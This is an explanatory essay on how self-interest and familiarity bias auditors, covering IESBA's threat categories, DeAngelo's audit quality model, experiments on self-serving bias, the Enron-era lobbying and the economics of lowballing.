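# How familiarity and self-interest bias audit results: evidence from financial and security auditing, and its use in AI assurance

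## What auditor independence means and how a biased audit would show

In an audit, an outsider examines an organisation's records or systems and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. In the most studied kind, the financial audit, an accounting firm tests a company's annual accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Security auditors test an organisation's defences and controls, and outside evaluators have begun to do similar work on AI companies. The audited organisation usually picks its auditor and commonly pays for the audit, and the two may work together for many years. Auditor independence means freedom from interests and ties that would bias what the auditor looks for, concludes or reports.

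A financial auditor promises "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error big enough to matter to someone who relies on them. The auditor does not recheck every transaction, so some risk of such an error remains. Auditing standards set no figure for how much risk is acceptable, though 5% is a common rule of thumb (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025, *The State of Audit Quality*). Shareholders, lenders and regulators rely on the auditor's opinion because managers know far more about the company than they do and have reasons to make it look good. According to *Measures for enhancing auditor independence* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2024), the protection an audit gives them also lowers what companies pay for capital.

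That saving helps explain why the client normally pays the auditor. The company gains from credible accounts, the law often requires it to hire an auditor, and it holds the books. Its investors are scattered, and none has much reason to pay for an opinion that anyone can read for free once it is published. The company often leaves the choice of auditor to its audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts and the auditor. In Spain, for example, the committee recommends an auditor, whose first contract runs for three to nine years. In its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) observes that people who use accounts generally accept that the client pays. It also classes any fee that an audit client negotiates and pays as a threat to independence.

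### Independence and the threats to it

The IESBA code distinguishes independence of mind, also called independence in fact, from independence in appearance. The first is the auditor's actual impartiality, and the second is whether a reasonable outsider who knows the relevant facts would consider the auditor impartial. An auditor whose husband owns shares in a client might judge its accounts fairly but would still fail on appearance. Another auditor might have no objectionable ties to a client but still be swayed by the fear of losing its business. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, regulators use rules such as compulsory rotation and fee limits to change appearances and incentives, hoping that impartiality follows.

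The code groups threats into five categories. More than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to the code, according to IESBA's overview, *The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*. The names of the five categories appear throughout the auditing literature.

| Threat | The risk | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | A financial or other stake of the auditor's own sways its judgment | The auditor owns shares in the client |
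| Self-review | The auditor goes easy on work that it or a colleague did earlier | A firm installs a client's financial system, then reports on how well the system works |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's cause until its objectivity suffers | The auditor lobbies for a law on the client's behalf |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or too trusting | A director of the client recently led the audit |
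| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor over a disagreement |

One circumstance can create several threats to independence. A client that supplies much of an audit firm's income gives the firm a stake in keeping it happy and can also easily intimidate the firm. The case most people remember is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. Payment by the client directly increases the auditor's self-interest, and long tenure (many consecutive years with the same client) increases familiarity.

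### Detection times reporting

The usual definition of audit quality comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*: the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. Written out:

audit quality = P(auditor detects the breach) × P(auditor reports it, once detected)

Quick and colleagues tie detection to the auditor's competence and reporting to the auditor's independence. Two equally skilled auditors might each find 80% of breaches. If the candid one reports 90% of those it finds, its audit quality is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the compliant one reports 50%, its audit quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Out of 100 breaches, both auditors find 80, but outsiders learn of 72 from the candid auditor and 40 from the compliant one.

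Self-interest mainly affects what auditors report. An auditor who has found a problem knows what they could lose by disclosing it, and looks for a reading of the rules that allows the accounts to remain unchanged. Self-interest can also affect what auditors detect. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant who tries to win a client by quoting a fee so low that it is difficult to do the work properly for that price.

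The effect of familiarity on audit quality is harder to predict. An auditor who has known a company for ten years knows where the awkward estimates are, but may also have stopped asking for the documents behind them. Vortelinos and Papaioannou (2025), in *External Audit Quality*, find that some studies of tenure point to complacency and others to deeper knowledge of the client. In DeAngelo's terms, knowledge might raise the candid auditor's chance of detecting a problem from 0.8 to 0.9, for a quality of 0.81. Trust might cut it to 0.5, for a quality of 0.45. Sympathy for the client can also make the auditor less likely to report a problem. From outside, a quality of 0.45 looks much like the compliant auditor's 0.40, but the remedies differ, because changing who pays would do little to make a trusting auditor check more carefully.

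### Why nobody sees the bias itself

A researcher could detect bias in a single audit only by knowing what was wrong with the accounts, what the auditor found, and what an impartial auditor with the same evidence would have reported. The public sees only the auditor's opinion, which is nearly always "clean", meaning the auditor raises no objection. Doxey and colleagues discuss a familiar thought experiment in which one auditor does no work and signs a standard clean report, while another does a thorough audit and signs the same report. Because most companies' accounts contain no material error, both reports will usually be right.

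Because material errors are rare, large differences in how auditors behave can also be hard to see. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies have a material error in their draft accounts. The candid auditor, at 0.72, would leave about 6 of these errors uncorrected, and the compliant one, at 0.40, would leave 12. Each would still have given an accurate opinion on about 99% of the companies. If half of the remaining errors are later discovered, a researcher would be comparing 3 cases with 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

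### What researchers count instead

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that an auditor had passed, have the best record of the available measures of audit quality. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, collected the allegations against auditors in 141 cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and 153 class action lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. They tested which of 14 common measures distinguished these cases from ones where the SEC or investors had pursued a company's managers but not its auditor. Restatements predicted all six of the most frequent allegations, including gathering too little evidence and lacking independence from the client. Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared 15 measures with confidential data on inspections by the American regulator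 and by the audit firms themselves. Only three measures, including restatements, agreed with both sets of inspections.

Some of the agreement that Rajgopal and colleagues found may arise because a restatement is one of the things that draw the SEC and plaintiffs' lawyers to a company. Most of their cases also ended in settlement, so the allegations remain unproven. A more serious problem is that if an auditor lets a misstatement through and nobody notices later, the audit counts as a good one. A restatement also looks the same whether the auditor missed the error or saw it and kept quiet.

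Going-concern opinions test more directly whether an auditor is willing to displease a client. These are published warnings that a company may not survive the coming year, and clients hate receiving them, so researchers look at which companies in distress got one. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that larger clients were more likely to receive the warning, the opposite of what one would expect if auditors favoured the clients that pay them most, and explained this as auditors protecting their reputations. But the measure covers only companies in trouble, and nobody knows the right number of warnings, since a company that survives may still have deserved one. In an earlier working paper, Aobdia also found that audits with going-concern opinions had more inspection findings against them, which he read as a sign that auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. If he is right, a study that treats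 every warning as evidence of independence will sometimes misread a weak audit.

Accruals are the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, and much of that amount rests on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers model the accruals that a company of a given kind would normally have, and treat the unexplained remainder as manipulation that the auditor let pass. This measure is useful because every company has accruals every year, but the remainder depends on the model, and an unusual business will have unusual accruals without anyone cheating. Rajgopal and colleagues tested a cruder version, total accruals. It predicted all six allegations on its own, but only one when the other measures were in the same regression.

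Researchers also look for companies that report profits just above zero, because someone may have adjusted the figures to avoid reporting a loss. The two validation studies conflict on this measure. In Aobdia's data, it was another of the three measures that agreed with both sets of inspections, but Rajgopal and colleagues found that companies with small profits were less likely to be the subject of any of the six allegations.

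A measure of audit quality can pass such tests and still be useless for studying bias. Rajgopal and colleagues suggest that research on independence might use the share of an auditor's total fees that comes from the audit. But that share depends on how much the auditor earns from consulting, so it cannot be used to test whether consulting fees bias auditors.

### What inspectors find

Inspectors examine the audit work itself. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews parts of selected audits each year and publishes the serious deficiencies, cases where it believes the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists 3 such audits out of 64. PCAOB staff picked 48 of the 64 for risk and only 12 at random, and the PCAOB warns that the selection does not represent the firm's audits as a whole and that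 results may not be comparable between years or firms. The inspectors work from the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they could pass a lenient judgment that the auditor had rationalized and documented well.

A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, calculated that inspectors found deficiencies in 1,451 of the 4,668 audits they reviewed at the largest firms from 2009 to 2022, about 31%. Only 37 led to a major restatement, according to figures published by the directors' association NACD. Doxey and colleagues take low restatement rates as evidence that audits are very good, and think the alarm over inspection results is misplaced. (Their corresponding author holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young.) The low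 count is less reassuring as evidence about bias, because it includes only errors that came to light and misses auditors who would have kept quiet about an error but have not yet encountered one.

Auditors may also work harder when they expect their work to be inspected. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that audit firms' internal inspections are often predictable and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that are later inspected. Those audits then look better than the rest.

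Inspection results can also depend on the inspector's own independence, so a study that uses them to measure audit quality could mistake a change in the inspector for a change in the auditors. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports that the combined deficiency rate of the four largest US firms fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that the latest Big Four drop was chance at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends would have implied a rate of 14% to 17%. Over the same period, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post treats a laxer regulator as a more likely explanation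 than a sudden improvement at four firms at once, but it acknowledges that any answer is speculation because the inspection process is confidential.

The most direct evidence would be the adjustments made before publication. Auditors find errors in draft accounts, propose corrections, and sometimes let the client refuse them. A record of what the auditor found and what it then waived comes closest to separating detection from reporting. But these records are in confidential working papers that few researchers see. They are also ambiguous, because a year without corrections may mean that the auditor was lenient or that the client was careful. And they don't include errors the auditor missed.

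### Who picks whom

Even with a perfect measure of errors, finding fewer of them where the auditor had served longer would not show that long service improves audits, because clients choose their auditors and auditors drop clients they consider dangerous. For example, if 20 of 100 new audits are at risky companies that restate 10% of the time and 80 are at safe companies that restate 1% of the time, the overall rate is 2.8%. If the auditors drop half of the risky clients over the next few years, the rate among the remaining 90 is 2%, so longer tenure looks beneficial even though no auditor has changed its conduct.

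A company that wants leniency can also choose a lenient auditor and keep it. In thesis work with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc found that companies prefer auditors with better inspection results, which is evidence that clients select on quality. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 audit committee members to each choose between 12 pairs of audit teams. A record of accurate opinions mattered most, but how well the auditor communicated with management and the committee mattered almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. Preferring good communicators is reasonable, but it also favours auditors whom managers find easy to deal with.

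DeFond and Zhang (2014) argue in *A review of archival auditing research* that audit quality cannot be fully separated from the quality of the client's reporting, because published accounts are the product of both. Tepalagul and a co-author reviewed research on auditor independence from 1976 to 2013 and found mixed evidence, probably partly because of weak measures and selection. Comparisons deserve more weight when neither the client nor the auditor made the choice, as when a law forces a change of auditor or a regulator assigns auditors at random.

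## The view that auditors cannot stay impartial toward a client who hires and pays them

The most pessimistic view of client-paid auditing comes from people who study judgment rather than accounting. Since 1997, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, the economist George Loewenstein, the management scholar Don Moore and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have argued, in various combinations, that being hired and paid by the client biases honest auditors as well as corrupt ones. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) wrote that under current arrangements it is "psychologically impossible for auditors to maintain their objectivity".

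Their argument rests on motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence unevenly in order to reach a conclusion one would like to be true. Psychologists call the resulting tilt in judgment a self-serving bias. The argument has six steps:

1. People who would gain from a conclusion read ambiguous evidence in its favour.
2. They do not notice themselves doing it, so they cannot correct for it by trying to be fair.
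3. Accounting leaves many questions without a single right answer.
4. A client that hires, pays and can dismiss its auditor gives the auditor a reason to want the accounts to pass.
5. Honest auditors will therefore approve some accounts that a disinterested accountant with the same evidence would reject.
6. Penalties for deliberate fraud will not stop them, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong.

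If this is right, self-interest tempts auditors to hide what they find and also keeps them from recognising some breaches at all.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes SEC hearings in 2000 at which the commissioners wanted an email or memo showing that an auditor had slanted an audit to protect consulting work. The industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues compare this demand for proof to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. The comparison is fair, but it also means no single audit could refute their theory.

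### Small concessions that add up

Moore and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that leads professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without realising it. In the first year of their four-year example, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes a little further, and the auditor does not object, because doing so would call last year's decision into question. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violation together.

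Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. People who have backed a course of action often back it further to avoid admitting a mistake. An auditor who refuses a client also suffers an immediate loss, such as a ruined working relationship or a lost account, while one who goes along only risks exposure years later. People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one. Auditors also answer to clients and superiors whose wishes they know, and research on accountability suggests that people in this position shift toward their audience's views and find reasons for doing so.

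The four-year story is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and Moore and colleagues give no data on how often audits go that way. The story also fits poorly with the claim that auditors are unaware of their bias. By the third year, the auditor in the story knows that the accounts break the rules, and penalties now fail to deter because they are distant and unlikely. Quicker and surer punishment might deter that auditor, but it would have less effect on one who sincerely believes the accounts are sound.

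### Two sides reading one file

Much of the evidence for self-serving bias comes from experiments on lawsuits, which *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews. Pairs of students read the same file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both knew they had the same information. Even so, each student's prediction of what the claim was worth and view of a fair settlement favored their own side. The further apart two players were, the less likely they were to settle.

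Babcock and Loewenstein say the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively. Players disagreed less when they read the file before learning which side they were on. Auditors never have that advantage because they know who the client is before they examine the accounts.

But litigants are entitled to want to win, and most of the players were students. Professional training does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 students at twelve American law schools to act as one side's lawyer, cite earlier work in which lawyers also made self-serving judgments of fairness when they represented a client. Still, a lawyer's job is to take a side, whereas an auditor's is closer to a judge's.

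### Auditors with and without a client

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 practising auditors at a Big Four firm five short cases on which accounting standards offered no clear answer. In one, a sporting-goods chain had sold 12,000 lifetime memberships at $70 each, along with some shorter ones, and counted all the money as revenue for the current year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them to appraise the company's accounting.

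Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Nine people withdrew their answers, and with the remaining 130 the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percentage point to about 15. The auditors also gave their own figures for each case, and those working for the company gave more favourable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

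The experimenters put very little pressure on the auditors, who met no client, stood to lose no fee and did not have to justify their answers. The participants also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman find it striking that the effect still appeared.

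The result may also have arisen because accountants advising an investor leaned toward caution, since a missed problem would hurt the investor more than a false alarm. The experiment had no group that worked for neither side, so it cannot show which group's judgments shifted. Even the auditors working for the company rejected about seven in ten of its proposals. The result is good evidence of bias, but it is far from showing that impartiality is impossible.

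### Paying people to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman ran two more experiments to test whether people can set a bias aside when they want to. Each experiment had 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same material about an internet company that was for sale. The agents first made a report that both the buyer and the seller saw. They then gave the experimenter a confidential valuation. For this valuation, they were told to be as impartial as they could and would earn a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert figure. Eight professors of accounting and finance had set that figure at $14 million.

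| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers' agents: average confidential valuation | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers' agents: average confidential valuation | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| How much sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure | $0.9 million | $1.1 million |
| How much buyers' agents thought their role had lowered theirs | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |

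The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated its effect. In the first experiment, their own estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In the second, 57% of them bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. The evidence better supports the claim that people notice some of their bias and correct too little for it than the claim that they do not notice it. In either case, an auditor who is trying to be fair would still be biased.

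The agents had already taken a public position, and they may have stuck to it privately to stay consistent. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge this alternative explanation, but reply that working professionals would feel the same pull even more strongly. The result is harder to apply to auditing for a bigger reason, which is that these agents began as advocates and only later had to act as judges, while an auditor is, at least officially, a judge from the start.

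### Whether the fee is what matters

The first of these two experiments also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, and others received a share of the buyer's or seller's gains. A third group received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", which the buyer or seller could award as they pleased, much as a client can reward an auditor. The method of payment made no significant difference to the confidential valuations. Even agents on a flat fee favored their own side, though they gained nothing by doing so.

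The second experiment paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well the agents knew the people they advised. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. Familiarity made no significant difference either. Agents who never met their buyer or seller favored that person by $1.4 million on average, while the other agents favored theirs by $3.5 million, but a gap that size could be due to chance.

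These null results are weak evidence. Each experiment had 56 agents spread over six conditions, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a sizeable effect. Talking about hobbies for a few minutes is also very different from working on audits together for ten years. But the experiments do suggest that working for one side is enough to bias people, whatever the fee. If so, capping fees would not be enough, and a new payer would help only if auditors stopped thinking of the company as the party they serve. Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing* describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in which researchers have since tried this with real auditors.

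Moore and colleagues reviewed the evidence on hiring and firing in 2006 and found little from outside the laboratory. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to avoid writing one. An audit firm may not need any particular client, but the career of the partner in charge can depend heavily on a single account. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence that this harms audits.

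### How much ambiguity a bias needs

Accounts contain ambiguity. Some assets trade so rarely that their value depends on the owner's assumptions, and the auditor must decide whether those assumptions are acceptable. According to the Management And Accounting Web's summary of *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore think that very little ambiguity is enough to produce bias, so they doubt that stricter accounting standards would help much. Their experiment with auditors cannot show whether they are right, because it used only cases where the standards were unclear.

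In testimony to the SEC, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein gave an example that fits their theory badly. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers held investments in companies that the firm audited. The rule against this was unambiguous, and the partners had advance warning that regulators would check, so a biased reading of unclear evidence does not explain why they kept the shares.

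Auditors also often notice when a client is trying to manage its earnings, that is, to steer its reported profit. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm about occasions when they believed a client was attempting this, and the auditors described 515. Auditors cannot recall attempts they failed to recognise, so the survey does not measure how many they miss. But in those 515 cases the auditor was suspicious and had to decide how to respond. That decision is at least partly conscious, and incentives and penalties can influence it.

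### What colleagues can do

Critics object that people playing a role for an hour have no professional norms to uphold, no colleagues checking their work and no fear of a lawsuit. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman consider the lack of a threat of punishment the most serious difference between their experiments and real audits. They also cite a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, in which auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm were less likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to the client. This suggests review by colleagues could counter some of the bias.

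King (2002), in *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, tested whether ties among auditors can offset misplaced trust in a manager. Students played in pairs, with the "manager" choosing how much of an investor's money to steal and the "auditor" choosing how much theft to expect. An auditor who expected little theft ran a cheap audit, which caught the manager 29% of the time. One who expected the most theft paid for a costlier audit, which did so 53% of the time. Trusting the manager was the auditor's best choice if the manager stole the minimum, but a losing choice if the manager stole the maximum.

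In half of the sessions, managers could send messages promising restraint, and could build a good reputation in five opening rounds where honesty cost them nothing. In half, the auditors formed a team: they wore name tags, chose a team name, worked together on a quiz and learned that the experimenter would publicly name whoever ran up the largest damages. Each combination had eleven pairs. King's 2000 draft gives these results:

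| Setting | Auditor chose to trust | Manager stole the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages, no team | 42% | 46% |
| Messages only | 68% | 62% |
| Team only | 31% | 34% |
| Messages and team | 48% | 51% |

The managers' promises were worthless, but they raised auditors' trust from 42% to 68%, and managers took advantage of it. Among auditors who belonged to a team, trust fell back to 48%. King concluded that social pressure among auditors can neutralise the bias, and that Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein went too far in calling impartiality impossible.

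King's experiment is good evidence against the claim that impartiality is impossible, but it is a poor test of how payment affects auditors' judgment. The auditors earned a flat fee, the manager could not dismiss them, and they paid damages when a theft went undetected, so they had nothing to gain by pleasing the manager. The manager's friendly manner and apparently good record misled them, which makes the experiment more relevant to familiarity than to self-interest.

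The team's influence also depended on what it punished. King's teams shamed members for losses from undetected theft, which pushed them toward caution. In a firm that promotes partners for keeping clients, colleagues might push auditors to be less cautious. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Moore and colleagues want the law to protect such groups, so on this point they are closer to King than the exchange over "impossibility" suggests.

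### Why the arrangement survived

Moore and colleagues explain why client-paid auditing survives despite its conflict of interest with a theory they call strategic issue cycling. An organised industry wins favourable rules while few people are watching, and defends them as good for the public. Eventually it overreaches and causes losses that people notice, and the scandal brings reform. When the outrage fades, the industry goes back to lobbying over the details of the rules, while scattered investors seldom organise a campaign of their own.

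Their main example begins in June 2000, when the SEC under Arthur Levitt drafted rules to stop audit firms from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audited. The accounting industry persuaded 46 members of Congress to call or write to Levitt, and some lawmakers threatened the SEC's funding. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent Levitt a letter saying that Andersen's double role as auditor and consultant was "valuable to the investing public". David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit, had written the letter. Levitt settled for a rule that let the firms keep consulting as long as companies disclosed the fees. He later called backing down the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

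The largest audit firms spent the most on lobbying when new rules were being considered, whether or not there had been a scandal. The five largest spent about $6.0 million in 1999, $9.0 million in 2000 and $5.9 million in 2001. In 2002, after Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had collapsed, the four surviving firms spent $8.0 million. These figures only partly fit the account given by Moore and colleagues, who say that shrewd lobbyists push when nobody is looking and back off when a scandal breaks.

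The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the reform that followed, created the PCAOB, made chief executives and finance chiefs personally answerable for their companies' accounts, and barred auditors from selling some consulting services to clients. Moore and colleagues think it improved the appearance of independence more than actual independence. For example, it required companies to change their lead audit partner every five years but not their audit firm, and it still allowed auditors to sell tax services.

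Ten years later, the PCAOB was considering mandatory rotation of audit firms, and Moore and Bazerman (2012), in *How can we prevent another Enron or worse*, complained that most of the investors who would benefit were absent from its panels. All this helps explain how a bad arrangement could last, but it is not evidence that the arrangement is bad, because audit firms would also lobby against a rule that cost them money and did no good.

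### What they would change

Mark Nelson, an accounting professor at Cornell, thought this verdict on Sarbanes-Oxley was premature. In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* (2006), he argued that Moore and colleagues had paid too little attention to how the reforms affected clients. A finance chief who is personally liable for the accounts may submit more accurate ones, which leaves even a biased auditor with fewer misstatements to approve. Nelson wanted more research on the effects of the new rules. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had exploited arguments like his to defend the system.

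Nelson's point about clients is valid no matter who benefits from it. But it shows only that auditors' bias may do less damage when managers have more to fear, not that auditors are unbiased. Research since then has not settled the matter, and *Auditor Independence in Fact*, a later review, still describes the findings of both experiments and studies of company data as mixed.

Moore and colleagues proposed five changes that would keep the basic relationship between auditor and client:

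- Audit firms would sell audits and nothing else.
- A company would hire its auditor for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to dismiss it, and would then have to change firms.
- Nobody who worked on an audit could take a job with the client.
- Auditors would make their own assessments instead of approving or rejecting the client's.
- The board's audit committee, rather than management, would choose the auditor.

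They reject the idea that disclosing a conflict is enough, partly because some experiments suggest that disclosure can make advisers more willing to give biased advice. They acknowledge that the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. A new auditor knows the company less well, but they consider a cosy relationship between auditor and client just as dangerous.

The case for having auditors make their own assessments comes from research showing that people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. The 2010 experiment partly tested this idea by having some auditors work out their own answer before seeing the company's, while others saw the company's first. The order did not significantly affect how often they approved the company's accounting or how much working for the company swayed them.

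Under all five changes, the client would still pay the auditor. A fixed term would remove the threat of dismissal, but an auditor nearing the end of a term would need new clients. Moore and colleagues expect this need to make auditors more careful of their reputations. It might, but companies that want leniency would also look for auditors known to be lenient.

Their alternative, which they take from a 2002 proposal by Joshua Ronen, is for an insurer to hire and pay the auditor. Companies would have to buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, but would no longer have to commission audits themselves. Investors could judge from the premium how far the insurer trusted the accounts. This proposal follows more directly from the argument than the other five changes do, because it removes the auditor's reason to please management. If the experiments are a guide, though, the auditor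 would then favor the insurer and might reject some accounts that deserve to pass.

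## The view that reputation, liability and expertise keep auditors honest

Economists who study auditing accept that an auditor has a financial reason to please its client, but many think it usually has a stronger reason not to. An audit is worth buying only if outsiders believe it. If an audit firm softens or omits what it found and the truth comes out, the firm risks losing every client that wants people to trust its accounts, and investors who lost money may sue it.

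Arruñada (2000) points out in *Audit Quality* that a company in trouble wants an auditor that will go along with it but that everyone else considers independent. When such a deception comes to light, the auditor's healthy clients suffer too, because investors start to doubt their accounts. Unlike investors, these clients cannot count on compensation from the courts, but they can leave or demand a lower fee. Arruñada therefore sees the conflict over independence as largely one between an auditor and its healthy clients. He thinks this helps explain why companies renew their audit contracts every year, even though the relationships typically last 30 to 40 years.

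Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman supported this view in the early 1980s with historical examples ranging from medieval English merchant guilds to the creation of the SEC. They argued that companies have their own reasons to buy independent audits. Arruñada cites American data from 1926, before the law required audits, showing that companies with more debt and more outside shareholders were more likely to buy them. Those companies evidently thought credibility was worth paying for, but the data do not measure how impartial their auditors were.

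### Why auditors bid below cost

DeAngelo developed the economic theory in two papers in 1981. She assumed that the first audit of a company costs more than later ones, because the auditor has to learn how the business works. If the first audit costs $150,000 and each later one $100,000, an auditor that expects to keep the client for five years will spend $550,000. Ignoring interest, it can break even by charging $110,000 a year. Competition for the contract pushes bids down to about that level, which is less than the first audit costs. Accountants call this "lowballing". The winner loses about $40,000 in the first year and earns it back over the next four.

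The client has little reason to leave in the second year, because a new auditor would also have to recover the cost of learning the business. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than the work now costs. It would lose $40,000 of future profit if the client left, which gives it a reason to please the client. The first-year loss doesn't add to that reason, because the money is gone whatever the auditor does. A ban on low first bids wouldn't remove the incentive, because the auditor would still know the client better than its rivals do and could still charge more than its costs.

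Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown that auditors face a significant learning curve. But the auditor's stake in the client may not depend on one. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* presents a model, tested in laboratory markets, in which lowballing and impaired independence arise instead because an auditor and its existing client know things about future audits that rivals do not.

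### When shading a report pays

Future profit from one client tempts an auditor to please it, while future profit from all the others gives the auditor a reason to stay honest. DeAngelo compared the profit from the other clients to a bond that the auditor forfeits if someone catches it cheating. Shading a report pays only if

p × V > q × (L + D)

where p is the chance that reporting the problem would cost the auditor the client, and V is the future profit from that client. On the other side, q is the chance that a shaded report comes to light, L is the profit from other clients who would then leave, and D is the cost of lawsuits and fines.

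In a simple example, two audit firms have clients that are each worth $1 million in future profit. At both firms, a client has a 50% chance of leaving if the auditor reports its problem, and a report that plays down the problem has a 5% chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, a quarter of the firm's other clients leave. Damages are set at zero for now.

| | Firm with 100 clients | Firm with 3 clients |
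| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss from reporting | 50% of $1 million = $500,000 | 50% of $1 million = $500,000 |
| Profit lost if the shading comes to light | 25% of $99 million = $24.75 million | 25% of $2 million = $500,000 |
| Expected loss from shading | 5% of $24.75 million = about $1.24 million | 5% of $500,000 = $25,000 |
| Chance of exposure needed for honesty to pay | Above 2% | Even certain exposure would only break even |

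The large firm is better off reporting, while the small firm is much better off shading. If exposure also cost each firm $5 million in damages, the small firm's expected loss from shading would rise to $275,000, still well below $500,000. Damages would have to exceed $9.5 million to change the small firm's decision, and a firm whose clients are worth $3 million in total probably could not pay that much.

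On these numbers, and without damages, an auditor needs more than 40 other clients of equal value for honesty to be more profitable. A small specialist may have three clients because only three companies need its services, so even the best firm in a new field can have too few. Such a firm could still have enough to lose if it also sold other services to customers who would leave after a scandal. A licence to practise would also help. If exposure ended careers worth $10 million in future earnings, a 5% chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $500,000, equal to the amount at stake.

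Size protects an auditor only if no single client provides a large share of its income. If one of the 100 clients were worth $30 million, a 50% chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $15 million, far more than the expected loss from shading. Arruñada qualifies DeAngelo's theory for this reason, because large audit firms tend to have large clients. Even in a large firm, a partner who depends on two or three accounts has the same incentives as a small firm. According to Arruñada, firms counter this by tying partners' pay to the whole firm's results and to the quality of their work, and by having staff from one region inspect the audits of another.

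### What lawsuits add

*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) distinguishes two effects of legal liability. It gives auditors a reason to avoid bad audits, and it makes a large audit firm a kind of insurer, because investors who lose money can claim against the firm. Arthur Andersen settled claims over its audits of Waste Management for $27 million, Sunbeam for $110 million and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona for $217 million. Problems with all three audits preceded the failure at Enron, so neither large claims nor a long client list reliably prevents bad audits.

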